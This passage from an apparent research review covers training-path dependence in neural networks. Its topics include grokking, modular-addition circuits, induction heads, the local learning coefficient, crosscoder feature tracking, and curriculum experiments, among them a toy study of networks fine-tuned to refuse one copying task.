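This measure equals 1 if a neuron uses one component and ½ if it divides its weight equally between the sine and cosine of one frequency. The average was 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones, so most neurons in both specialised in one frequency. In the Ising task, neurons near the output tracked the grid's energy in both kinds of network. This energy depends on how many pairs of neighbouring spins point in opposite directions.

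Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that both routes lead to the same features. This is reasonable for the type of feature, but the evidence doesn't show that the networks were identical in detail. Concentration measures whether a neuron has one frequency, not which one. The Ising networks were also less uniform than the overall result suggests. In three of the grokked runs, some neurons followed the balance of up and down spins instead of the energy.

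The networks differed more in how compactly they encoded their features. The researchers removed growing fractions of each layer's weights, smallest first, and recorded test accuracy. They defined compressibility as 1/(1 − *A*), where *A* is the average accuracy over all fractions, from removing nothing to removing everything. A network with perfect accuracy until 96% of its weights were removed, and zero accuracy after that, would score 25.

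As *w*₀ decreased, steadily trained addition networks became more compressible and their training loss rose slightly, with a linear relationship between the two. Grokked networks were less compressible, and *w*₀ had no significant effect on them. The most compressible steadily trained network scored 25, which the paper's abstract describes as 25 times smaller than the base model and five times the compression achieved in grokking.

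Weight decay may explain part of the difference in that headline comparison, because the most compressible network had ten times as much of it as the networks in the main comparison. The contrast was still large when weight decay was fixed at the higher value. Networks with *w*₀ = 2 needed about 32% of their weights to keep 95% accuracy, while networks with *w*₀ = 1 needed only 5%. But concentration on single frequencies had almost broken down in the smallest networks, and increasing weight decay by another 30% stopped them from learning at all. The 25-fold compression therefore did not preserve the same features in fewer weights.

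| Setting | Compressibility | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, batch size 64 | Higher with steady learning and small *w*₀ | Mostly one frequency per neuron on both routes |
| Addition, batch size 64, ten times the weight decay | Up to 25 | Single-frequency structure nearly gone in the smallest networks |
| Addition, batch size 200 | No significant gain at small *w*₀ | No significant difference in concentration |
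| Ising | No clear relationship with *w*₀ | Mainly energy on both routes |

The tasks also differed during the plateau. In the addition task, frequency concentration rose before accuracy did, as Nanda and colleagues' account predicts. The Ising networks showed no sign of developing their feature in this period, when training mostly shrank the weights. Grokking therefore does not always involve a hidden circuit that forms before accuracy rises.

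### Separating the route from the starting point

Changing *w*₀ alters both the starting weights and the route, so either could have caused the difference in encoding. The results suggest it was the starting weights. Among grokked networks, larger *w*₀ lengthened the delay but had no clear effect on compressibility. Among steadily trained networks, compressibility changed with *w*₀ even though none of them had a long plateau. If the plateau determined the encoding, we would expect roughly the opposite.

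A direct mechanism is also plausible. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) cites earlier work showing that smaller starting weights can concentrate a two-layer network into fewer effective neurons. The result at batch size 200 suggests that a network can grok without ending up with a noticeably different encoding.

A cleaner experiment would start every network from the same large weights. One group would train normally and grok. The other would train briefly with strong weight decay, to shorten the plateau, and then continue under the normal settings. Any lasting difference between the groups would then have to come from the route, though the experimenter would still need several seeds per group.

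Whatever its cause, a difference in encoding affects how easy a network is to interpret. A circuit that uses only 5% of the weights has far fewer connections to trace. But the most compressible addition networks also had the least specialised neurons, so each remaining connection may have been harder to explain. Ease of interpretation also depends on when the network is inspected, because compressibility peaked soon after generalisation and then fell as neurons became more specialised. In grokked networks, the peak was 67% above the final level.

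### Clocks and pizzas

The method Nanda and colleagues described is often called the clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks with a slightly different design learn another method. The clock algorithm has to multiply sines and cosines, which attention can do because it multiplies one function of the input by another. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with a version whose attention was constant, on addition modulo 59.

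The constant-attention network also placed numbers on circles, but it averaged the two positions instead of multiplying. The midpoint of *a* and *b* is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name pizza. The midpoint may lie on either side of the centre, so the network takes absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. It then uses the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t* to double the angle. The two algorithms score an answer *c* as follows:

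clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is a weakness when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. The pizza network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three. The clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

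Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two designs in different proportions. As the share of normal attention increased, networks changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to change. Some networks appeared to combine the two. All of them had perfect validation accuracy, so their outputs alone did not reveal the change. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks had circular representations, and the share was about 12% or lower in deeper ones. The researchers did not explain most of the non-circular networks.

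Two later papers, by overlapping teams, argue that these differences are less fundamental than they appear. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats clock and pizza as versions of one procedure. This procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is in every group. The paper shows that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in its trained networks fit this well.

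Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute that the clock occurs naturally. They examined the inputs to the hidden neurons, one frequency at a time, across hundreds of trained networks. Both attention designs produced the same disc of midpoints, and so did one of Zhong and colleagues' own clock networks. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. A network that received the representations of the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, produced a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. The disc is a projection of this surface, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as one family.

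This is good evidence against a sharp division at the first hidden layer, but Zhong and colleagues still measured real differences in the networks' outputs. On their scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean that confidence depends strongly on the distance between *a* and *b*, their main pizza network scored 0.17 and their main clock network 0.85. The newer analysis also assumes that each neuron responds to a simple sum of two waves, which may not hold for the non-circular networks.

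Much of the dispute is about how finely to describe an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues changed the architecture, which matters more for understanding the effect of training paths. Their experiments show that one training set allows several solutions, but not that the order or timing of training can select among them.

### Borrowing an embedding to skip the plateau

An embedding is a table that lists the numbers a network starts its computation from for each possible input. An experimenter can fix these numbers in advance or let training adjust them like other weights. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of embedding could decide whether a network grokked. A network given sines and cosines as inputs memorised and generalised at the same time, while one given an arbitrary code for each number grokked, even after they had tuned the size of the initial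 weights.

To obtain a useful embedding automatically, they then trained a very small network until it had partly generalised, copied its embedding into a larger network through a random matrix, and trained the larger network as usual. In one test, the small network had reached only 30% accuracy on new sums when they copied its embedding into an eight-layer transformer. The transformer then generalised with little delay, and total training time, including the small network's, was about one fifth of the time needed to train the transformer from scratch. Copying the embedding worked well only if the small network had begun to grok.

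Xu and colleagues also discuss how Minegishi and colleagues nearly eliminated the delay by applying a lottery-ticket mask. As with other tickets, finding the mask requires training the full network first. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tested another kind of transplant, reusing embeddings and whole transformers that had already grokked on modular arithmetic tasks.

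Xu and colleagues report speed and accuracy, which don't establish whether the final circuit changes, but their design gives some reason to think it does. The small network's embedding had four dimensions, and the larger network's embedding was that embedding multiplied by another matrix, so it could never have more than four independent dimensions. Each circle needs two dimensions, for its sine and cosine, so the larger network had room for only two separate circles, while Nanda and colleagues' main network used five. The larger network may also have inherited its frequencies from the small one. Comparing the frequencies in the small network, the larger network and several networks trained from scratch would test this directly. Some of the networks trained from scratch should have a random four-dimensional embedding, to separate the effect of the transferred features from the effect of having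 fewer dimensions.

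## Abrupt stages in language-model training

In grokking, progress measures show slow changes inside a network before its performance suddenly improves. Language models also change abruptly at certain points in training, even when their average loss falls smoothly. These stages are obvious places to try to redirect training, but preventing one would have a lasting effect only if it causes what comes after it, rather than merely coinciding with some other change.

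Some apparent jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, accuracy climbs from 3% to 59%. According to Barez and colleagues, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures such as the loss on single examples.

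### Induction heads

The best-studied stage is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed in 34 transformers. If token B came after token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again. Suppose a story mentions the "Dursleys", which the model reads as "D", "urs" and "leys", and the name comes up a second time:

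1. At the first mention, a head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "leys" now also records that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second mention, the model reaches "urs". The induction head, in a later layer, matches this token against the records at earlier positions and attends to "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys", which raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

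The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues could identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens. A standard transformer needs at least two layers to implement the rule, because the second head uses the first head's output.

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The difference was less than 0.15 before a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, which means the model typically gave the correct token 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. It stayed there for the rest of training in both large and small models. Induction heads formed over the same period, and the loss curve had a small bump. Over this period, models became better at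 predicting the end of a repeated "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

Two interventions suggest that the heads cause the improvement, at least in small models. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. The second intervention changed the architecture so that each head could match against a mixture of the current and previous tokens, which made the first step unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training.

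For large models the evidence is only correlational, and some of it comes from just 15 checkpoints per run. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge a possible common cause. Models might learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. The mechanism may also change after the window, even though the score stays constant. Barez and colleagues describe later work in which some induction heads turned into heads that represent the task illustrated by a set of examples. Induction heads may therefore be a step towards these later heads, but showing this would require preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether the later heads still form.

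The stage may also be less abrupt inside the network than in the loss curve. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined a small transformer in which the loss fell suddenly as the induction circuit formed. Barez and colleagues report from this work that many heads developed the behaviour gradually and that their contributions added up to a sharp change. First-layer heads also contributed directly to the output early in training, but blocking this contribution at the end of training lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

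How soon an induction head emerges depends partly on the data. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that this time grows with the square of the context length in a simplified transformer. They also proved that training stayed within 19 dimensions of weight space, and found that only three of these accounted for the head's emergence.

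### Suppressing grammatical attention during training

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested directly whether one stage causes another. The researchers trained BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. During training, some of its attention heads come to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure and measured it by how well the heads' attention recovered the grammatical links in sentences that linguists had labelled.

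The structure appeared abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss. Soon afterwards, the model improved on BLiMP, a grammar test made up of pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score, so random guessing passes half the items. The structure appeared before the improvement in grammar in three runs, and this order remained visible with continuous measures.

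Order alone doesn't establish a cause, and natural variation between runs gave no sign of one. Across 25 seeds, models with more grammatical attention had neither lower loss nor better grammar scores. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to

loss = prediction loss + *s* × Σ *a*(*i*, *j*)

where the sum covers all pairs of grammatically related words and *a*(*i*, *j*) is the strongest attention that any head gives to that connection. A positive *s* suppresses the structure and a negative *s* promotes it. Some models trained under suppression or promotion throughout. Others began with *s* = 0.001 and switched to *s* = 0 at a chosen step. The table shows averages over three seeds:

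| Grammatical attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar score | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Permanent suppression clearly harmed grammar. This is much better evidence of a causal role than the comparison between seeds, which may have failed because every seed acquired the structure and the differences between them were small. But a permanently suppressed model is penalised both for developing these heads and for using them, so its low score could reflect an effect on learning, on use, or on both. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty might affect something closely related to grammatical attention.

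Brief suppression improved the model slightly. At 100,000 steps, the loss was 0.02 lower, a statistically significant difference, but the grammar scores did not differ significantly. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at that checkpoint, which probably exaggerates the benefit. By 300,000 steps, the advantage had disappeared.

Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of brief suppression to competition between strategies. With grammatical attention suppressed, the loss began to fall quickly at around step 6,000, earlier than in normal training, as the model learned to use more distant words. A short period of suppression might give this alternative strategy a head start. The timing complicates this explanation. Normal models acquire grammatical attention well after step 10,000, so suppression that ended at step 3,000 must have changed something that came before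 grammatical attention rather than delayed it. Grammatical attention then appeared earlier and more strongly than in normal training.

The switching time had a larger effect. Models released well before step 6,000 could still acquire the structure abruptly. Models released after they had adopted the alternative strategy never showed the sudden rise, although the penalty no longer applied, and their overall performance suffered only moderately. Models released during the transition to the alternative strategy did worst on every measure. The pattern was similar when the researchers gave every model 50,000 steps after its release, so a lack of training time doesn't explain it. This is the clearest evidence of path dependence in a language model among the results on abrupt stages, because the final objective was the same and only the time of the switch differed.

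Even the brief intervention may have had a lasting effect. Late in training, the CKA score between briefly suppressed and normal models was close to the score between two normal models trained from different seeds, but the predictions of suppressed and normal models still differed more than those of two normal models. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only three seeds per condition.

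### Measuring stages with the local learning coefficient

Olsson and Chen had to know which structure to look for. Developmental interpretability, a research programme on how structure forms during training, aims to detect stages without knowing this in advance. Its main tool is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how many ways the weights can change without raising the loss.

For a minimum *w**, let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

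*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

where λ is the LLC, *c* is a constant and *m* is a second geometric quantity, often equal to 1. In an ordinary bowl with two weights, the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. In the two-weight network, whose solutions form a curve, the region is a strip around that curve with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A lower LLC means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, and researchers often interpret this as a simpler model.

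Nobody can compute this volume for a large network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead estimated the LLC by starting at a checkpoint and taking many small, noisy steps that tend to keep the loss low. An additional term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

LLC ≈ *n*β (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

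where *n* is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. In the ideal case, each ordinary curved direction adds ½ and each flat direction adds nothing, which agrees with both two-weight examples.

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve briefly levelled off. They then checked what else had changed:

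| Training steps | What the language model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases, and the use of word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, with a sharp gain in in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No major change found |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before this was visible in the attention patterns or outputs. A second transformer, trained to infer a linear rule from examples, also went through five stages. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them, and later got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. Runs with other seeds had similar stages.

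The reason to expect a connection between the LLC and learning comes from Bayesian statistics. As the number of examples *n* grows, a Bayesian learner favours the region of weight space with the smallest value of approximately

*n* × loss + λ log *n*

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. Bayesian inference favours the simpler solution until about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate one after that. This could explain why learning sometimes proceeds in jumps, but gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. In the usual account, complexity also rises with each jump, whereas the LLC fell during the third stage of the language model and during two stages of the other model. Hoogland and colleagues have no full explanation for these falls and do not claim that changes in the LLC cause the stages.

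Two different networks can have the same LLC. The two-weight networks that end at (1, 1) and (1.82, 0.55) both have an LLC of ½, although they respond to a new target at different speeds. Because of the symmetry of clock arithmetic, two networks that differ only in their frequencies can also have the same LLC over all possible sums, so the LLC can't be used to tell which frequency a training schedule produced.

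*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) compared transformers trained on different numbers of regression tasks. Depending on the number of tasks, a model may learn a general method or one specialised to its training tasks. Yet the LLC curves followed broadly similar trends, except with very few tasks and in some intermediate cases. Similar curves are therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

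Another weakness is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but researchers estimate it throughout training, when the weights are usually not at one. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) restricts the estimate to individual attention heads. Barez and colleagues report that this version grouped heads by their roles and helped reveal a new circuit for common word combinations, but that it requires a lot of computation and has worked only on toy models. They add that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a stage before it happened.

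### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

A more detailed approach is to follow individual features. Two sparse autoencoders trained on different checkpoints give separate lists of features, and as Paulo and Belrose found, even two trained on the same network disagree. A crosscoder avoids having to match separate lists by learning a single list for all the checkpoints:

*f* = σ(Σₜ *W*_enc,ₜ *h*ₜ + *b*)  and  *ĥ*ₜ = *W*_dec,ₜ *f* + *b*ₜ

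Here *h*ₜ is the activation at checkpoint *t*, and *f* contains the strengths of the shared features. Each feature has its own direction at every checkpoint, given by a column of *W*_dec,ₜ. If that column is almost zero, the feature is absent at that checkpoint.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, or after about 2 billion tokens. Feature directions from before this point were nearly at right angles to those from after it. The directions then rotated more slowly, and most features persisted once they had formed.

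More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was moderate (0.31). In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features linked to induction appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after the window that Olsson and colleagues found for induction heads. The findings come from different models, but they are compatible if the general mechanism forms first and more specialised features use it later.

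Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also measured how much each feature helped Pythia-1B choose verbs that agree with their subjects, at checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word fragment "-ans" lost most of its influence by the end, while one for prepositions mattered only at the end. A feature for the noun "woman" had 55% of its total influence at the first checkpoint, 10% at the second and 34% at the third, so a feature's influence can fall and then rise again. Across the models they studied, features specific to one token or language gradually gave way to more general ones. This looks like merging, although a crosscoder does not show whether the old features combined or new ones replaced them.

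A feature's meaning seems to settle before its direction does. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that directions kept drifting after features had a clear meaning and became stable only late in training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by training separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints and matching features that fired on the same tokens. It found about 50 long-lived features in each of two Pythia models. Most of these (73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger) were already present at step 1,000, when the smaller model still predicted text poorly.

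Removing all the long-lived features raised the smaller model's loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of equally general but less persistent features, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In the larger model, the increases were 0.52 and 0.14, a clear difference. Stecher and colleagues describe the long-lived features as a scaffold largely selected in the first 1% of training. But resetting these features to their directions at step 1,000 raised the loss about as much as removing them. Later training therefore determines how the network uses the features, even if early training settles what they respond to.

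Persistence is also hard to separate from ease of detection. Autoencoders recover some features much more reliably than others, so the long-lived group may partly consist of features that the tool can find every time. Crosscoders reduce this problem, but they assume that a feature can be identified by the inputs that activate it. If a feature gradually came to respond to different inputs, a crosscoder might show one feature vanishing and another appearing. Anyone designing a training schedule would also need a comparison between seeds, which is still missing. If a run with another seed selects different long-lived features in its first 1,000 steps, that period would be a promising time to intervene.

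### When in-context learning fades

An ability can also disappear while the loss is still improving. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues (2023) in which small transformers could label an item either by using examples in the prompt or by recalling the label from training. The models first learned to use the examples, but with further training they came to rely on recall instead. Regularisation such as weight decay affected how long the first ability lasted. A researcher who stopped training when that ability was at its peak would have found a different mechanism from one who trained for longer.

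*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examined why another strategy later replaces in-context learning. The later strategy is a hybrid, in which the model recalls the label from its weights but also relies on that label being present in the prompt. The two strategies compete, but they share parts of their circuits, so learning one can also help the model learn the other. In-context learning appears first because it is faster to learn, and the hybrid eventually replaces it because it suits the data better in the long run. When the researchers made the example in the prompt exactly match the item to be labelled, this long-run advantage disappeared and in-context learning persisted.

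In-context learning was therefore temporary in these models. The result doesn't imply that ordinary language models lose the ability, since Olsson and colleagues found that it stayed stable for the rest of training. Natural text constantly introduces new names and topics that a model cannot recall from its weights, which probably keeps in-context learning useful.

### A shared order of skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that different models acquire skills in similar orders, which may be surprising if a small early change can redirect training. They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, on 91 tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a skill as acquired at the first checkpoint where accuracy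 passed a fixed threshold.

The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned skills averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 (1 means identical orders). Liu and colleagues report 45 pairs, although the nine models they list make only 36. Copying came first, followed by simple text operations, finding facts in a passage, logic, and finally multi-step arithmetic. Combined tasks usually came after their components. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that ordinary pretraining produces a stable order of skills even though nobody designed one. They also predicted the learning curve of a combined task from tasks with similar internal representations. These predictions explained 68–84% of the variation on average.

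This suggests that training paths vary less than their sensitivity to random seeds would imply. Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues, who found that capabilities usually emerge at similar times across seeds, although a few runs differ substantially. Much of this order probably comes from the data, since models learn frequent words and simple word statistics first.

However, the agreement disappeared when Liu and colleagues defined acquisition relative to each model's own best score, so it may arise partly because models take longer to reach any fixed score on hard tasks. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, which can raise the correlation if every model fails the same tasks. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, too far to show what happens while induction heads form. The order also describes only the models' behaviour, not the circuits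 that produce it.

All of these models also trained on broadly mixed text. Their agreement shows that the order in which models learn skills is stable when nobody tries to change it, but not how far a deliberate curriculum could alter it.

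## The order of the training data

Language models trained on mixed text learn skills in a similar order without anyone arranging it. Researchers can also impose an order by training a model on one task at a time or by changing the proportions of a mixture during training. These schedules can put one kind of data first for thousands of steps, while the order-swap formula gives the effect of exchanging only two batches.

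### Features learned first take up more of the representation

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of the same input, a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. Each feature had its own output, so neither was more useful than the other, and the trained networks computed both perfectly on new inputs.

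The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained:

*R*² = 1 − E‖*h*(*x*) − *ĥ*(*x*)‖² / E‖*h*(*x*)‖²

Here *h*(*x*) is the layer's activations for input *x* minus their average, *ĥ*(*x*) is the best linear prediction of *h*(*x*) from the feature's value alone, and E is an average over test inputs. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. For a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" half the time, this share is proportional to the square of the distance the activations move when the answer changes. A tenfold difference in share therefore means the activations move about three times as far for the easy feature as for the hard one.

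The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, so either its simplicity or its early start could explain its larger share of the variance. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until the networks had learned it, then added the other. Training on the easy feature first changed little, because networks learn it first anyway. The gap narrowed when the hard feature came first, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

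Part of the remaining gap comes from how the measure treats hard features. A network can use different intermediate features to work out whether a sum is odd, and a prediction from the final answer alone misses the variance due to those features. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with every possible pattern of the four relevant digits. The gap remained large when networks had learned both features together, but when they had learned the hard one first, it vanished and sometimes reversed slightly. Learning order therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference in these networks.

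Features present in 10% of inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier. But some of the difference would appear regardless of when the features were learned, because a feature that rarely changes contributes less variance even if it moves the activations just as far.

The bias towards early features has exceptions. In ResNets, a type of image classifier, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour faster. With the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature.

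A feature may be prominent because the network learned it early, not because it is important, and this is the main consequence for interpretability. In the networks with two features, the two directions along which activations varied most separated inputs by the easy feature and showed almost nothing of the hard one. A researcher who looked only at those directions would miss half of what the network computes. Yet when Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations along the hard feature's direction, they could reverse the network's answers about that feature without affecting the easy one, and this took a smaller push than the easy feature needed.

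Strongly represented features can also dominate comparisons between networks, as they do with CKA. Using a related measure, the 2025 follow-up found that networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, while networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other. Changing which feature comes first in training could therefore change such scores.

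### Two copying tasks learned together or in turn

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found that learning order can also affect which circuits perform a task. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. For "dfmkp", the answer is "d" under the first rule and "p" under the second. Each sequence contained four solved examples that followed the same rule, then a fifth string that the network had to solve by inferring the rule from the examples.

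One group of networks trained on a balanced mixture, with each rule in half of the sequences throughout. The other group trained on an annealed mixture, which contained 90% copy-last sequences for the first 10 epochs, moved gradually to 50:50 by epoch 90, and stayed there for another 30 epochs.

| | Balanced | Annealed |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that reached 90% accuracy on new sequences | 22 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
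| The same, with fresh training sequences every epoch | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Copy-first accuracy without second-layer attention | 51.9% | 2.1% |
| Copy-last accuracy without second-layer attention | 42.9% | 99.1% |

Most balanced networks stayed near 50% accuracy on new sequences, as they would if they picked the first or last symbol at random. Their training loss kept falling, which suggests that they were memorising. But memorisation can't be the whole reason they failed, because no balanced network generalised even when fresh sequences every epoch made memorising useless. Annealing may succeed because copying the last symbol is right nine times out of ten at first, so the network can master one rule before it has to distinguish between two.

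The last two rows of the table show the effect of ablating second-layer attention in networks that had generalised. Balanced networks got each task wrong about half the time, so they may still have found both candidate symbols without being able to tell which rule applied. Annealed networks still copied the last symbol almost perfectly but nearly always failed to copy the first. We would expect this if they copied the last symbol by default and needed second-layer attention only to override that.

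Activation patching provided evidence for the difference. Bruijns and colleagues changed the answers in a sequence's four examples to follow the other rule, which made the network switch rules. They then restored one activation from the original run and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. They tested the attention keys, which help determine which positions a head reads from, and the input to the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately.

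| Restored activation in the second layer | Task | Balanced: accuracy recovered | Annealed: accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | Copy first | 99.8% | 81.2% |
| Attention keys | Copy last | 99.3% | 39.0% |
| Feed-forward input | Copy first | 0.2% | 54.9% |
| Feed-forward input | Copy last | 0.1% | 89.3% |

In balanced networks, both tasks depended on the attention keys. In annealed networks, copy-first depended mainly on the keys and copy-last mainly on the feed-forward layer, with considerable overlap. The annealed results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 21 to 37 percentage points, so the average pattern does not describe every network.

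### Teaching a network to refuse only one task

Developers often fine-tune language models to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes the models start refusing harmless ones too. To create a simple version of this problem, Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned their networks to output a refusal symbol for one copying task and keep performing the other. The task to be refused made up 90% of the fine-tuning data.

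Annealed networks learned to refuse the right task and seldom refused the other. Balanced networks refused both for part of fine-tuning, then recovered on the task they were supposed to keep. Before fine-tuning, a balanced network's final activations for the two tasks pointed in almost the same direction, while an annealed network's were nearly perpendicular. Further patching showed that refusal used the components that had performed the original tasks. If both tasks use the same pathway, training the network to refuse one would plausibly affect the other at first.

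Of the balanced networks, the comparison includes only the 22 that generalised, and these may be unusual. Results with other settings reduce this concern. Under some of those settings, balanced networks generalised consistently, and those that happened to develop specialised components refused the wrong task less often. Across all two-layer networks, the correlation between specialisation and the peak rate of wrong refusals was −0.70. In four-layer networks it was only −0.21, so the relationship may be much weaker in deep models.

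Annealing also changed how much of each task the networks saw. Copy-first made up about a third of their training sequences and half of the balanced networks'. In another test, Bruijns and colleagues kept the mixture at 85:15 throughout training, and all five seeds generalised whichever task was more common. These networks also made fewer wrong refusals. An unequal mixture is therefore enough, probably because it leads a network to learn the common task first. This fits the view that learning order shapes the circuits, but a developer may not need a changing schedule to get the benefit.

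### Early exposure to broken rules

The second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues used short artificial biographies and rules such as "anyone named Bob is a builder". In one schedule, 40% of the sentences broke a rule throughout training. In the other, the share rose from 5% to 80% but still averaged 40%. The models on both schedules then trained only on sentences that followed the rules.

After this fine-tuning, both groups rarely broke rules when they generated text freely. The researchers then gave them openings that triggered a rule, such as a sentence about Bob that stopped just before his job, and measured the probability of a wrong ending. Networks trained on the rising schedule gave wrong endings a lower probability and relied more on first-layer attention from the gap to the word that triggered the rule. When the researchers blocked this attention, wrong endings became more likely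 in both groups, but the increase was larger for the rising schedule.

The two schedules finished on different data, however, so the networks began fine-tuning from different states and had different amounts to correct. Three additional schedules help to separate early from late exposure:

| Rule-breaking sentences at the start | At the end of pretraining | Wrong endings after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
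| 5% | 80% | Low |
| 5% | 5% | Similarly low |
| 80% | 5% | High |
| 80% | 80% | Similarly high |

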